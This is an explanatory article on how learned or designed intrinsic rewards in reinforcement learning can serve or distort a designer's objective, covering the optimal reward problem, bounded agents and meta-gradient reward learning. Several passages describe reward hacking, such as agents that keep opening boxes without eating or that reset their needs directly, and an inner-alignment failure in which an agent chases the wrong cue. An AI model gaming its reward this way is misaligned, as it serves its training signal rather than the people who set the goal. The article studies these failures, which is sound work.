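# When Learned Intrinsic Rewards Preserve or Distort the Designer's Objective

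## The designer's objective and the reward an agent learns from

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical signal chosen by the designer. The reward can directly measure what the designer wants, such as games won or cans collected, but such measures often arrive too rarely or too late to teach the program much. Designers therefore often train the program on a reward that differs from their objective, such as a bonus for visiting new places or a formula found by automated search. This can give the designer more of what they wanted than the direct measure would have, but it can also produce a program that excels at something the designer did not ask for.

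### The basic terms

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, divides the interaction into steps. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and selects an *action*. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of selecting each available action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy in response to the rewards.

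Take a forager that lives for 1,000 steps in a corridor. It can step left, step right, open a box, eat or wait. It starts beside a box of food. Opening the box takes one step, and the food stays within reach for the next step only; then the lid closes and the box refills. The forager can therefore eat at most once every two steps, or 500 times in its life. Ten squares away stands a second box, always empty, whose lid snaps shut at once, so that the forager can open it on every step. The designer wants one thing, food eaten. (The example simplifies an experiment by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, where both boxes held food. The empty box is an addition that makes the trouble easier to see.)

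*Return* is reward added up over time, and the agent learns to maximise its expected return, whatever the next reward happens to be. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. If $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ the one after it and so on, the return is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma \, r_2 + \gamma^2 \, r_3 + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent myopic. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

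The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. Suppose the forager earns a reward of 1 per meal, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and follows the policy of opening the box and eating. Opening the box earns no reward, but it takes the forager from a state with a value of about 4.7 to one with a value of about 5.3. The opened box has the higher value because a meal comes on the next step and another on every second step after that. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, explains that the agent receives rewards directly but has to estimate values from experience, and selects actions by those estimates.

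### Where the reward comes from

An animal's reward signals arise in its own brain, for example in the dopamine system. Singh and colleagues therefore consider the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which an arrow labelled "reward" runs from the environment to the agent, seriously misleading for animals. They divide the environment into an external part, which contains the corridor and the boxes, and an internal part, which contains the animal's own body, including whatever turns events into reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, borrows psychology's distinction between a reward, such as food, and a reward signal, which is the brain's response to it. The number in the equations corresponds to the reward signal.

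*Finite Markov Decision Processes* draws a compatible boundary, placing reward computation inside the body of the animal or robot but outside the agent, because "agent" covers only what the learner can change at will. If a learner could set its own reward to a million, it would have no task left. In the forager, a circuit turns "lid opened" or "food eaten" into a number, and the learning part receives that number but cannot rewrite the circuit.

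Nothing in the corridor therefore determines what the reward should be, and the designer can put any function into the circuit without changing the objective. Changing the discount factor also leaves the objective unchanged. Barto, Singh and Lewis stress in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that the discount factor is a setting of the agent, while food eaten over a lifetime is counted the same way whatever that setting is.

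There are thus two functions to keep apart. The *objective* is what the designer wants maximised; papers also call it extrinsic reward, objective reward or, in evolutionary settings, fitness. An *intrinsic reward* is a reward the agent trains on that is not itself the objective, whether a designer wrote it, evolution produced it or an algorithm learned it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, use the term internal reward. Very often the agent trains on a *mixed reward*, the sum of the two with a weight $w$ on the intrinsic part:

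$$r_{\text{mixed}} = r_{\text{objective}} + w \, r_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

For the forager, $r_{\text{objective}}$ is 1 for each meal and $r_{\text{intrinsic}}$ is 1 for each box it opens, full or empty.

The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology, where it describes doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. In 1950 Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles with no outside reward. Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can't be sharply separated by where they come from or by whether they are learned. All reward signals arise inside the animal, and most depend on both internal and external conditions. The pleasure of food varies with hunger, and curiosity needs something external to be curious about. Singh and colleagues cite two findings against the idea that intrinsic reward is a taste an animal learns because exploring has led to food before.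 Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned such an association. A learned association also fades unless food keeps following, whereas the chance to explore remains rewarding.

They conclude that the difference is one of degree. Evolution gave animals a liking for exploration for the same reason it gave them a liking for food, because both helped them reproduce, and the two differ in how directly they helped. An engineer can still draw one sharp line between the objective, which is whatever the designer declares it to be, and everything else the agent is rewarded for. Opening the food box is one step from a meal, and walking towards the box is further off. Opening the empty box leads to no meal, but an intrinsic reward for opening boxes gives the same reward for it.

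### Three senses of "preserve"

A reward can preserve the designer's objective in three senses. It can have the *same optimal policies* as the objective. It can give the *same ranking* of all policies, including suboptimal ones. Or it can lead to a *good score*, meaning that a particular agent trained on the reward does well on the objective.

Lifetime totals for three of the forager's possible policies show how far apart these can lie.

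| What the forager does for 1,000 steps | Meals (the objective) | Mixed reward, w = 0.5 | Mixed reward, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the food box and eats, over and over | 500 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Walks to the empty box and opens it until the end | 0 | 495 | 1,980 |
| Eats 100 meals, then waits | 100 | 150 | 300 |

At a weight of 0.5, the mixed reward has the same optimal policy as the objective, which is to stay at the food box and eat. But it ranks an afternoon with the empty box above 100 meals, whereas the objective ranks the meals higher. Skalse and Abate (2024) state in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards that rank all policies alike must share their optimal policies, but can share their optimal policies and still rank other policies differently. This difference matters for any agent that stops short of the optimum, since its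 behaviour then depends on how the reward ranks the suboptimal policies.

Comparing the numbers that two rewards assign to each event doesn't show whether the rewards rank policies the same way. Skalse and Abate note that multiplying a reward by a large positive constant changes the numbers but not the ranking, and that a reward with tiny values is almost equal to its negative but ranks policies in the opposite order.

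*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that an added reward keeps the optimal policies under every possible objective if and only if it keeps the whole ranking of policies under every objective. One possible objective is zero everywhere, so all policies tie for best. If the added reward keeps the optimal policies there, all policies must still tie, which means the added reward alone gives every policy the same return. It then shifts all returns by the same constant under any other objective and cannot reorder them. A bonus for opening boxes does not meet this condition at any positive weight, because it gives a forager that opens boxes more than one that waits. At a weight of 0.5, it kept the best policy only because of how these two boxes happen to work.

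At a weight of 2, the best policy changes. An agent that spends its lifetime at the empty box earns 1,980, compared with 1,500 for eating, and the policies with the highest mixed reward involve no meals. This reward does not preserve the objective in the sense of keeping the same optimal policies.

A myopic forager with $\gamma = 0$, trained on the same reward, learns which action in each state earns the most on the very next step. In front of a closed food box, only opening earns anything, a reward of 2, so it opens the box. In front of the opened box, only eating earns anything, a reward of 1, so it eats. Walking towards the empty box earns nothing on the next step, so it never sets out. After training it eats 500 meals, the maximum possible, even though this reward has the wrong optimum. If it had trained on the objective itself, which rewards only food, all five actions in front of a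 closed box would have earned zero. It would then have opened the box only by chance and scored poorly.

Sorg and colleagues aim for this third kind of preservation when they select internal rewards by how well they serve the designer's goals. It is the most practical of the three kinds and the most fragile, because it depends on the agent as well as the reward. If the weight stays at 2 but the forager does learn the best policy for its reward, the outcome depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying at the food box has a discounted return of about 15 and walking to the empty one about 7, so the forager stays and eats its 500 meals. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are about 150 and 181, so the forager, now the most far-sighted of the three, abandons the food for good and eats nothing. (For the same reason, Skalse and Abate define "same optimal policies" and "same ranking"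 only for a given environment and discount factor.) A designer who had tried both weights on the myopic forager would have counted 500 meals each time and could not have told which weight was safe.

### Two links that can break

Between the objective and what a trained agent does lie two links, and either can fail without the other.

When the reward is a poor stand-in for the objective, an agent can score well on the reward used in training and badly on the objective, which is usually called *reward hacking*. The far-sighted forager at a weight of 2 has learned its reward perfectly, so the fault lies in the reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program rewarded for taking pieces, which might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Sutton and Barto conclude that a reward should express what the designer wants and never how to get it, and that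 hints about how to get it belong in the agent's starting policy or starting value estimates. This advice is sound for an agent that can find a good policy for whatever reward it gets, but the myopic forager cannot, and a reward for food alone leaves it close to helpless.

Some goals can't be expressed exactly by a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that a goal must satisfy five conditions to be expressed this way. Four are the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth requires that adding the same event before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor. A designer who wants the forager to eat from as many different boxes as possible has a goal that violates the fifth condition. One meal from a red box is as good as one meal from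 a blue box. But if a meal from the same red box comes before each, the first future still includes only one box, while the second includes two. The difference has grown from zero to one, and multiplying zero by a factor can't produce one. Unless the forager's observations include a record of where it has eaten, such a reward can only approximate this goal.

An agent can end up pursuing something other than what it is rewarded for, even when the reward is exactly right. It chooses actions using estimates of value, which it learns from the places it has been. Suppose the reward is 1 per meal and nothing else, and every food box in training is red. The agent's estimates may come to depend on the colour, and in a new corridor it may keep opening empty red boxes, even though doing so was never rewarded. *Inner alignment* is the question of whether what a trained system pursues matches the objective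 used to train it. A milder failure is that the agent has not learned what to do in some places. In another of their 2009 experiments, Singh and colleagues found that an agent that had learned to shuttle between food and water had a mostly random policy in the parts of the grid it seldom visited.

The two failures look alike from outside because the forager goes hungry in both cases, but they need different repairs. A better reward fixes the first but may not help with the second, where the reward was already correct.

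Both links can also hold throughout training and break later under *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which someone selected a reward or a policy and the conditions in which the agent uses it. For example, if the myopic forager starts and learns beside the empty box instead of the full one, then at either weight, once it has tried the lid, it will keep opening that box for the rest of its life and never eat.

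## Why a different reward can serve the objective better

A bonus for opening boxes helped the myopic forager eat, and a designer with a real agent needs a way to find such a reward. The most direct way is to try many rewards on the agent and keep the one that leads to the highest score on the objective. Singh and colleagues defined this search precisely in 2009, and researchers now call it the *optimal reward problem*.

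### The optimal reward problem

The search needs an agent $A$, with its learning algorithm and all its limits, and a set $R_A$ of candidate rewards. It also needs a fitness function $F$, which scores a whole life on the objective, and a probability distribution $P(E)$ over the environments in which the designer wants the agent to do well. In the version that Singh and colleagues published in 2010, the optimal reward is

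$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E \rangle} \big[ F(h) \big]$$

To evaluate a candidate reward $r_A$, the designer draws an environment $E$ from $P(E)$ and lets the agent live a whole life in it, learning from $r_A$. This produces a history $h$ of everything the agent observed and did, which $F$ scores. The designer repeats this for many environments and many lives and averages the scores (the two $\mathbb{E}$ symbols stand for averages). The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average. The agent learns only from $r_A$, and the designer uses $F$ only to compare candidates.

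In the forager example, $P(E)$ contains a single environment, the corridor with the forager starting beside the food, and $F$ counts meals. The candidate rewards give the bonus for opening boxes a weight of 0, 0.5 or 2. A weight of 2 ties for the most meals when the forager is myopic but yields the fewest when it is far-sighted, so the optimal reward depends on the agent.

If the candidates include the objective itself, written as a reward (1 for each meal and 0 otherwise), the optimal reward can never do worse than the objective, because the optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average. Sorg (2011) adds in the doctoral thesis *The Optimal Reward Problem* that this result holds even if the agent discounts later reward and the designer does not.

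The guarantee covers only the average over $P(E)$, so the agent may still do worse in some of those environments than it would have with the objective as its reward. It applies only to the agent used in the search, and it gives no assurance outside $P(E)$. Beside the empty box, the myopic forager never eats with either bonus, whereas one trained on food alone would wander and sometimes reach a meal. In practice, a search also estimates each average from a limited number of lives, so the winner among thousands of candidates may owe part of its lead to luck. Singh and colleagues did not claim to find the true optimum, and their argument needs only rewards that do better than the objective itself.

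### The boxes experiment

Their main test used a larger environment similar to the forager's corridor, a 6 by 6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Two of the four corners each hold a box, and the six possible placements give six equally likely environments. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. A closed box always holds food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat during that step, because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent is satiated for one step after a meal and hungry the rest of the time. Fitness is the number of meals in a lifetime.

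The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally took a random one. Each candidate reward assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and box positions, regardless of where the agent stood. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 candidates and scored each one using the learning and exploration rates that worked best for it.

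They ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition, lives lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the step condition, lives lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so no reward could produce a meal during that time.

The baseline rewards expressed only the objective, giving one value after a meal and a lower value at all other times. Even among these, the agent learned better from some than from others. The best gave a slightly negative value for hunger. Because the agent's estimates start near zero, every action it tries then looks worse than the ones it has not tried, so it explores. Rewards that gave exactly zero for hunger did much worse.

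In both conditions, the best reward overall beat the best objective-only reward. The values were as follows.

| What the agent senses | Constant: best reward | Constant: best objective-only | Step: best reward | Step: best objective-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
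| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best reward function gives a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box, which has no value under the objective. It also gives more than twice as much for a meal when the other box is open as when it is closed, though the designer values the two meals equally. In the step condition, every reward is negative while the agent is hungry, but the reward for opening a box is the least negative. The agent therefore spends the foodless half of its life "playing" with the boxes, and has already learned how to reach them when food appears.

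These rewards also led the agent to run back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the walk to the other box usually takes fewer, so an agent that shuttles eats more than one that waits. The agent trained on the best objective-only reward mostly stayed beside one box until it closed. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability to make shuttling the better strategy. The experiment therefore shows that a search can find a useful intrinsic reward where one exists, but not how often ordinary tasks have one.

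Some of the 54,000 candidate rewards produced agents that kept both boxes open even more of the time than the winning reward's agents did, but ate less because they opened boxes without taking the time to eat. These agents were reward hacking, and their rewards had the same ingredients as the best one in different proportions. The search rejected these candidates only because it counted meals and not open boxes.

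An earlier experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* measured how much the proportions matter. The agent gained fitness by eating but could not eat while thirsty, and drinking did not itself add fitness. Among 3,240 candidates, every reward that beat the best objective-only one penalized thirst. But the benefit peaked when thirst lowered the hungry agent's reward by 0.04, and it held only in a narrow range around that value. Rewards that favored quenched thirst too strongly produced agents that drank a great deal and ate little.

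This explains why Singh and colleagues still endorse Sutton and Barto's warning against putting hints in the reward, at least for designers who write rewards by intuition. They claim that good hints exist and that an extensive search can find them. That claim doesn't support a reward that nobody has tested against the objective. For example, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studied hand-built rewards for relieving an agent's internal needs. Across several tasks, agents learned to use an action that reset the needs directly.

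The boxes also show that the reward captures knowledge that holds across environments. Food comes from opening boxes in all six environments, and the search builds this into the reward. The locations of the boxes vary, so the agent has to learn them in each life and store them in its table of estimates. If opening boxes didn't lead to food in some other environment, the same reward would distract the agent there.

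### Why limited agents gain

Training an agent on a reward that differs from the designer's objective can produce more of what the designer wants than training it on the objective itself. Sorg and colleagues attribute this to the agent's limits. They call an agent *bounded* if limits on its planning, memory, perception or learning keep it from finding the best policy for its reward. Their thesis, which is also the title of their 2010 paper, is that internal rewards mitigate agent boundedness.

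To make this precise, they compare six agents. The columns below differ in the agent's settings, meaning everything about the agent except its reward, from learning rate to architecture.

| | Settings fixed in advance | Best settings the designer can afford | Best settings with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the objective | A | B | C |
| Trains on the best available reward | D | E | F |

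Measured by the objective, the six agents satisfy

$$A \le B \le C \le F, \qquad A \le D \le E \le F, \qquad B \le E$$

because each step to the right or downwards only adds options to choose from. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that for many environments and budgets E is strictly better than B. In other words, a designer who has already tuned everything else can still gain by changing the reward. Finding the best affordable settings is itself intractable, so their experiments compare A with D. That is weaker evidence, since better settings might have closed some of the gaps.

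An agent with no limits has nothing to gain. C can follow any rule at all for turning histories into actions, including the rule that scores highest on the objective, and no choice of reward can lift F above that. C and F must therefore tie. The 2010 paper prints this conjecture as a tie between "E and F", which does not fit the reason it gives, since E is a limited agent. Sorg's thesis settles the matter. It reduces the table to four agents with new letters and states that the two unlimited ones, C and F in the paper's lettering, perform equally well. As the designer can afford better agents, the room for a helpful intrinsic reward shrinks. (A reward selected for a weak agent may still do harm in a strong one.)

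Sorg and colleagues tested this by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. The environment was a 3 by 3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent could always see the worm. It learned a model of what each action does, used it to look $d$ steps ahead, and took the action with the highest predicted reward, choosing at random among ties. From the worst position, a meal was eight steps away. An agent that looked only three steps ahead often found no food in any of its plans, so all the plans tied and it moved at random.

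The candidate rewards had two parts:

$$R = \beta_E \cdot [\text{ate a worm}] + \beta_c \left( 1 - \frac{1}{c} \right)$$

Here $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after two steps earns the agent half of $\beta_c$, and repeating it after a hundred steps earns 99%. A positive $\beta_c$ rewards the agent for doing what it has not done lately, so it searches the corridors systematically until the worm comes within its planning range.

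At depth 0 the agent did not plan, so no reward could help it. At depth 8 and above, the objective already produced the best possible behaviour, and the searched reward only matched it. At depths in between, the searched reward led to more worms, in some cases as many as planning two steps further ahead would have. Sorg's thesis notes that the score in these experiments was the long-run average, which ignores how quickly an agent learns. The gain therefore came from better behaviour after learning, not from faster learning.

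The next experiment kept the corridors but limited what the agent could see. The agent could now plan ahead without limit, but it saw the worm only when on the same square, and it had no memory of where it had already looked. The figures are averages over 200 runs of 200,000 steps, and the last column gives their product.

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
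|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the objective | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Moving at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Trained on the best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unlimited, remembers where it has looked | – | – | 0.1153 | about 23,000 |

The agent trained on the objective fails because its model is wrong. A worm stays where it is until the agent eats it, so an empty corridor end stays empty for as long as the agent waits there. But the agent has found worms at the ends of corridors before, so its model predicts that one may turn up even where it has just looked, and the agent keeps checking the same spot. In Singh and colleagues' version of the experiment, with lives of 10,000 steps, this agent ate 1.09 worms on average. A life twenty times as long brought it less than one more worm.

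The agent with the best reward ate more than 8,000 times as much as the agent trained on the objective, but this ratio exaggerates the benefit of the reward. The agent trained on the objective moved randomly only to break ties, and almost any extra exploration would have helped it eat far more. A fairer comparison is with an agent that moved randomly, which ate about a twelfth as much as the agent with the best reward. It is still striking that a designer who cares only about worms gets so many more of them from a reward that gives eating little weight.

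Singh and colleagues observe that a reward which provably leaves the best policy unchanged could not have helped here. The agent was already following the best policy according to its faulty model, so a reward could bring lasting improvement only by changing the behaviour the agent settled on.

An agent with a different limitation needs a different reward. In another of Sorg and colleagues' grids, a dark room covers two squares that the agent cannot tell apart, so it never learns to cross. When trained on the objective, it walks in and out of the same side, though its model predicts that it will come out on the other. The search found a reward with a weight of −0.963 on the model's errors, which in effect punishes the agent for going where it predicts badly. The agent then took the longer route around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 when trained on the objective.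 An agent with a good memory would probably walk through the room, so it would not need a reward that teaches this detour.

These grids were all built to show particular limits. Acrobot, a standard benchmark in which an agent swings a two-part arm until its tip rises above a line, is more independent evidence. The objective was to finish in as few steps as possible, and the best reward found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1. This reward helped at every level of detail in the agent's representation of the arm's position except the coarsest.

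### When the best reward reverses the designer's preferences

The best reward can differ from the objective by more than a bonus for useful habits. In an experiment in Sorg's thesis, an agent can eat worms at one corner of a grid, or carry a worm to another corner and use it to catch a fish. The designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. Eating worms is easy to learn, but fishing takes much longer because the agent has to carry the worm all the way without eating it.

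Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lives of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For the shortest lives, the best reward was slightly positive for eating worms and zero for eating fish. For lives of roughly 12,000 to 25,000 steps, it was high for worms and strongly negative for fish. The agent could have learned to fish in that time, but it would not have lived long enough to make up for what it lost while learning. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward was high for fish and negative for worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait.

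Agents trained on the objective did worse at every lifetime. They switched to fishing only when their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps, even though Sorg had also searched for the constant to add to their reward that made them explore best. The lifetime at which fishing became the better choice also depended on the agent. An agent that acted at random more often was more likely to eat the worm on the way, so it needed a longer lifetime before fishing was worthwhile.

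For a life of 20,000 steps, then, the reward that best serves a designer who prefers fish is one that punishes fishing. Anyone who inferred the designer's preferences from that reward would wrongly conclude that the designer prefers worms to fish. The reward would also keep the agent eating worms if it lived longer than planned.

Economists have reached a similar view of human preferences. Singh and colleagues cite Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued in 2006 that a creature with a perfect understanding of the world would do best to care only about its number of descendants, but that creatures without this understanding do better if they have evolved to value intermediate things such as food and sex. Sorg adds their example of the fear of snakes, which persists even after people are told that a particular snake is harmless. The fear is useful because people are not good at telling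 snakes apart, and a mistake can be fatal.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the same framework to ask why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. Their Q-learning agents trained on a weighted sum of the objective, the difference between the reward and what the agent expected, and the difference between the reward and a fixed aspiration level. In a wide range of environments, agents with the best weights did better on the objective than agents trained on it alone. Results below the aspiration level reduce the agent's reward, which pushes it to try something else, much as the negative value for hunger did in the boxes experiment. But agents whose aspirations were too high did worse, and the extra terms didn't help where many options were nearly alike.

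### Computation spent on the reward or on planning

None of these results includes the computation needed to search for the reward. In the boxes experiment, running 200 lives of 10,000 steps for each of 54,000 candidates would come to 108 billion simulated steps, before any tuning of the learning rate. Sorg's thesis describes a method that needs less computation because it uses gradients to adjust the reward during the agent's life, but leaves open whether that computation would help more if used elsewhere, for example in deeper planning.

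*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two ways a different reward can help a limited agent. In *weak mitigation*, some reward exists that makes the agent do better on the objective than it would if the objective were its reward, however hard that reward is to find. In *strong mitigation*, under a fixed limit on computing time, an agent that spends part of its time looking for a good reward must outperform one that spends all of it pursuing the objective. Each agent may use its best settings within the limit, so the one that doesn't search can use the time it saves to plan further ahead.

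The design nests one search inside another. An inner program, the actor, plans and acts to maximise its current reward. An outer program, the critic, chooses that reward and uses the objective to learn which choices work. One version of the critic treats the candidate rewards like slot machines with unknown payouts. It has to keep each reward in place for a while before judging it, because the reward's effect on the actor's behaviour takes time to show.

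In a small foraging grid, the nested agent did better when the limit was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Above that, the ordinary agent did better, and it behaved optimally when it could plan 11 steps ahead. The tie between unlimited agents would suggest this result, since searching for a reward takes time and doesn't help an agent that already plans well enough.

The crossover point depended on the task. Two further tests used a planner that samples possible futures instead of examining them all. The crossover point was about 8 milliseconds in a larger grid when the agent had a correct model of its environment, and about 2 milliseconds in a grid with dark rooms, where the model was wrong. When the agents had to learn their models in these two grids, the nested agent was ahead at every time limit tested, partly because its rewards for exploration also improved the model.

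In a task where a taxi has to fetch and deliver a passenger, however, a critic that searched for a single fixed reward did badly. A critic that changed the reward with the situation, in effect giving the taxi a series of subgoals, beat the ordinary agent at time limits below about 4 milliseconds. It also did poorly once the actor had to learn its own model, possibly because the actor kept changing while the critic was learning what each reward did.

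The largest test was the board game Othello, which has roughly $10^{28}$ positions. Over 30,000 games, the critic used gradients to adjust a reward with one weight for each square of the board. At the most demanding planning settings, the nested agent took nearly twice as long per move as an ordinary agent with the same settings. Given equal time, it still scored better by planning less and using a better reward. All the games were against a single fixed opponent, so it is unclear whether the learned weights would help against a player with a different style.

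## Learning an intrinsic reward by gradient

Singh and colleagues could try 54,000 rewards on their box-opening agent because each reward was a short list of numbers. A neural network that computes a reward from a screen image has many thousands of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and nobody can try every combination. The designer can instead calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect how well an agent that learns from the reward does on the objective. Together, these effects form a gradient called the *meta-gradient*. Calculating it requires differentiating through the agent's learning updates, because the reward affects the objective only by changing what the agent learns.

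### Two nested loops

In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) worked out this calculation for agents that learn by policy gradient. Such an agent has a policy with parameters $\theta$, which it updates after each stretch of experience to make actions followed by a high return more likely. The intrinsic reward has its own parameters, $\eta$. One round goes as follows.

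1. The agent plays an episode with its current policy and records both the objective's reward and the intrinsic reward.
2. The inner loop updates the policy to increase the mixed return, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \, \nabla_\theta J_{\text{mixed}}(\theta)$$

3. The outer loop estimates how the new policy does on the objective alone, traces that result back to $\eta$ by the chain rule, and updates the reward with step size $\beta$:

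$$\nabla_\eta J_{\text{objective}} = \nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{objective}} \; \nabla_\eta \theta', \qquad \eta' = \eta + \beta \, \nabla_\eta J_{\text{objective}}$$

The factor $\nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{objective}}$ measures how a small change in the new policy would affect the objective. The factor $\nabla_\eta \theta'$ measures how a small change in the reward would have affected the new policy. The objective's own reward drops out of $\nabla_\eta \theta'$ because it doesn't depend on $\eta$. For an action $a_t$ taken in state $s_t$, what remains is

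$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha \, w \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t} \, \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i, a_i) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $r_\eta$ is the intrinsic reward, $w$ its weight and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. Strictly, step 3 needs a fresh episode played with the new policy. Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and correct for the mismatch by weighting each action by how much more or less likely the new policy makes it.

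We can work through the arithmetic using the forager, with one policy parameter, $\theta$, and one reward parameter, $\eta$, both starting at 0. The forager is myopic and stands in front of a closed food box, which it can open or wait. It opens the box with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so $p$ starts at 0.5. Its immediate reward is $\eta$ for opening the box and 0 for waiting. The objective is its expected number of meals over the next two steps, which equals $p$ if it already eats whenever the box is open.

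The slope of $p$ at $\theta = 0$ is $p(1-p) = 0.25$. With $\alpha = 4$, the inner update gives $\theta' = 4 \times 0.25 \times \eta = \eta$. Because $\eta$ is still 0, the forager learns nothing in this round, but the outer loop can still calculate how a different reward would have changed the number of meals. Raising $\theta'$ slightly would add meals at a rate of 0.25, and raising $\eta$ would raise $\theta'$ at a rate of 1, so the meta-gradient is 0.25. With $\beta = 4$, $\eta$ becomes 1. In the next round, the inner update moves $\theta$ to 1, and the forager opens the box 73% of the time.

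If the box were the empty one, and opening it made the forager miss a meal elsewhere, the objective would be $1-p$. The meta-gradient would be −0.25, and $\eta$ would fall to −1. The outer update has the correct sign in both cases because its objective includes meals that arrive one step too late to affect the forager's own learning.

### One agent on one task

Earlier gradient methods had learned rewards only for agents that plan with a model of their environment, and only the reward changed during learning. In the 2018 experiments, the policy and the reward changed together during a single run on a single task.

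Zheng and colleagues added a learned intrinsic reward to a standard agent on 15 Atari video games, with the game score as the objective. After 50 million steps, the agent with the learned reward outscored the standard agent on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine. On 13 games it also beat an agent that received a constant bonus for staying alive. The comparison with the standard agent somewhat favored the learned reward, because they reported the best of 24 combinations of two extra settings while the standard agent kept its defaults.

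A test on five simulated robots is cleaner because they did not tune the settings for each robot. They made the objective's reward harder to learn from by accumulating it and delivering the total every 20 steps. Adding the learned reward helped four of the robots and hurt the fifth, which had four legs. They then trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone, so that the objective could influence the policy only through the reward network. Three robots did about as well as with the mixed reward, one did worse and one did better. A bonus for staying alive could not have produced these results, because it gives a robot no reason to move forward.

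### A reward that outlives the agent

When a reward and a policy are learned together, it is hard to tell whether the reward contains anything that a new agent could use. To separate the two, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained the reward across many agent lifetimes. The agent starts each lifetime with a random policy and a task drawn from a distribution, then plays many episodes. Only the reward network carries over to the next lifetime. This method addresses the optimal reward problem using gradients instead of exhaustive search.

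The later method differs from the 2018 method in three ways. The policy trains on the intrinsic reward alone. The outer loop maximises the objective's reward over the agent's whole lifetime instead of over one episode. The intrinsic reward comes from a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next. This network receives the agent's entire history, consisting of states, actions, episode endings and rewards from the objective. The policy receives only the current state.

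A lifetime can include thousands of policy updates, and tracing a gradient through all of them is infeasible. Zheng and colleagues cut the gradient off after five updates. To account for what happens later, they trained another recurrent network, the *lifetime value function* $V$, to predict the objective's reward over the rest of the life. The return used in the outer loop is then

$$G_t \approx r_{t+1} + \gamma \, r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n \, V(\tau_{t+n})$$

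where the $r$ terms are the objective's rewards and $\tau_{t+n}$ is the history up to that point.

They tried the method in four small grid worlds.

| World | What the agent has to find out | Episodes in a lifetime | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Which square in four rooms is the invisible goal | 200 | Visiting new squares until the agent finds the goal, then going straight back to it |
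| Random ABC | What three objects are worth: A from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, C from 0 to 0.5 | 50 | Trying A and C once each, then choosing the better one, and avoiding B |
| Key-Box | The same values, now inside boxes that need a key | 5,000 | Collecting the key before going to a box |
| Non-stationary ABC | Which of A and C is worth 1 and which −1, with a swap every 250 episodes | 1,000 | Going to the good object, but less firmly just before a swap |

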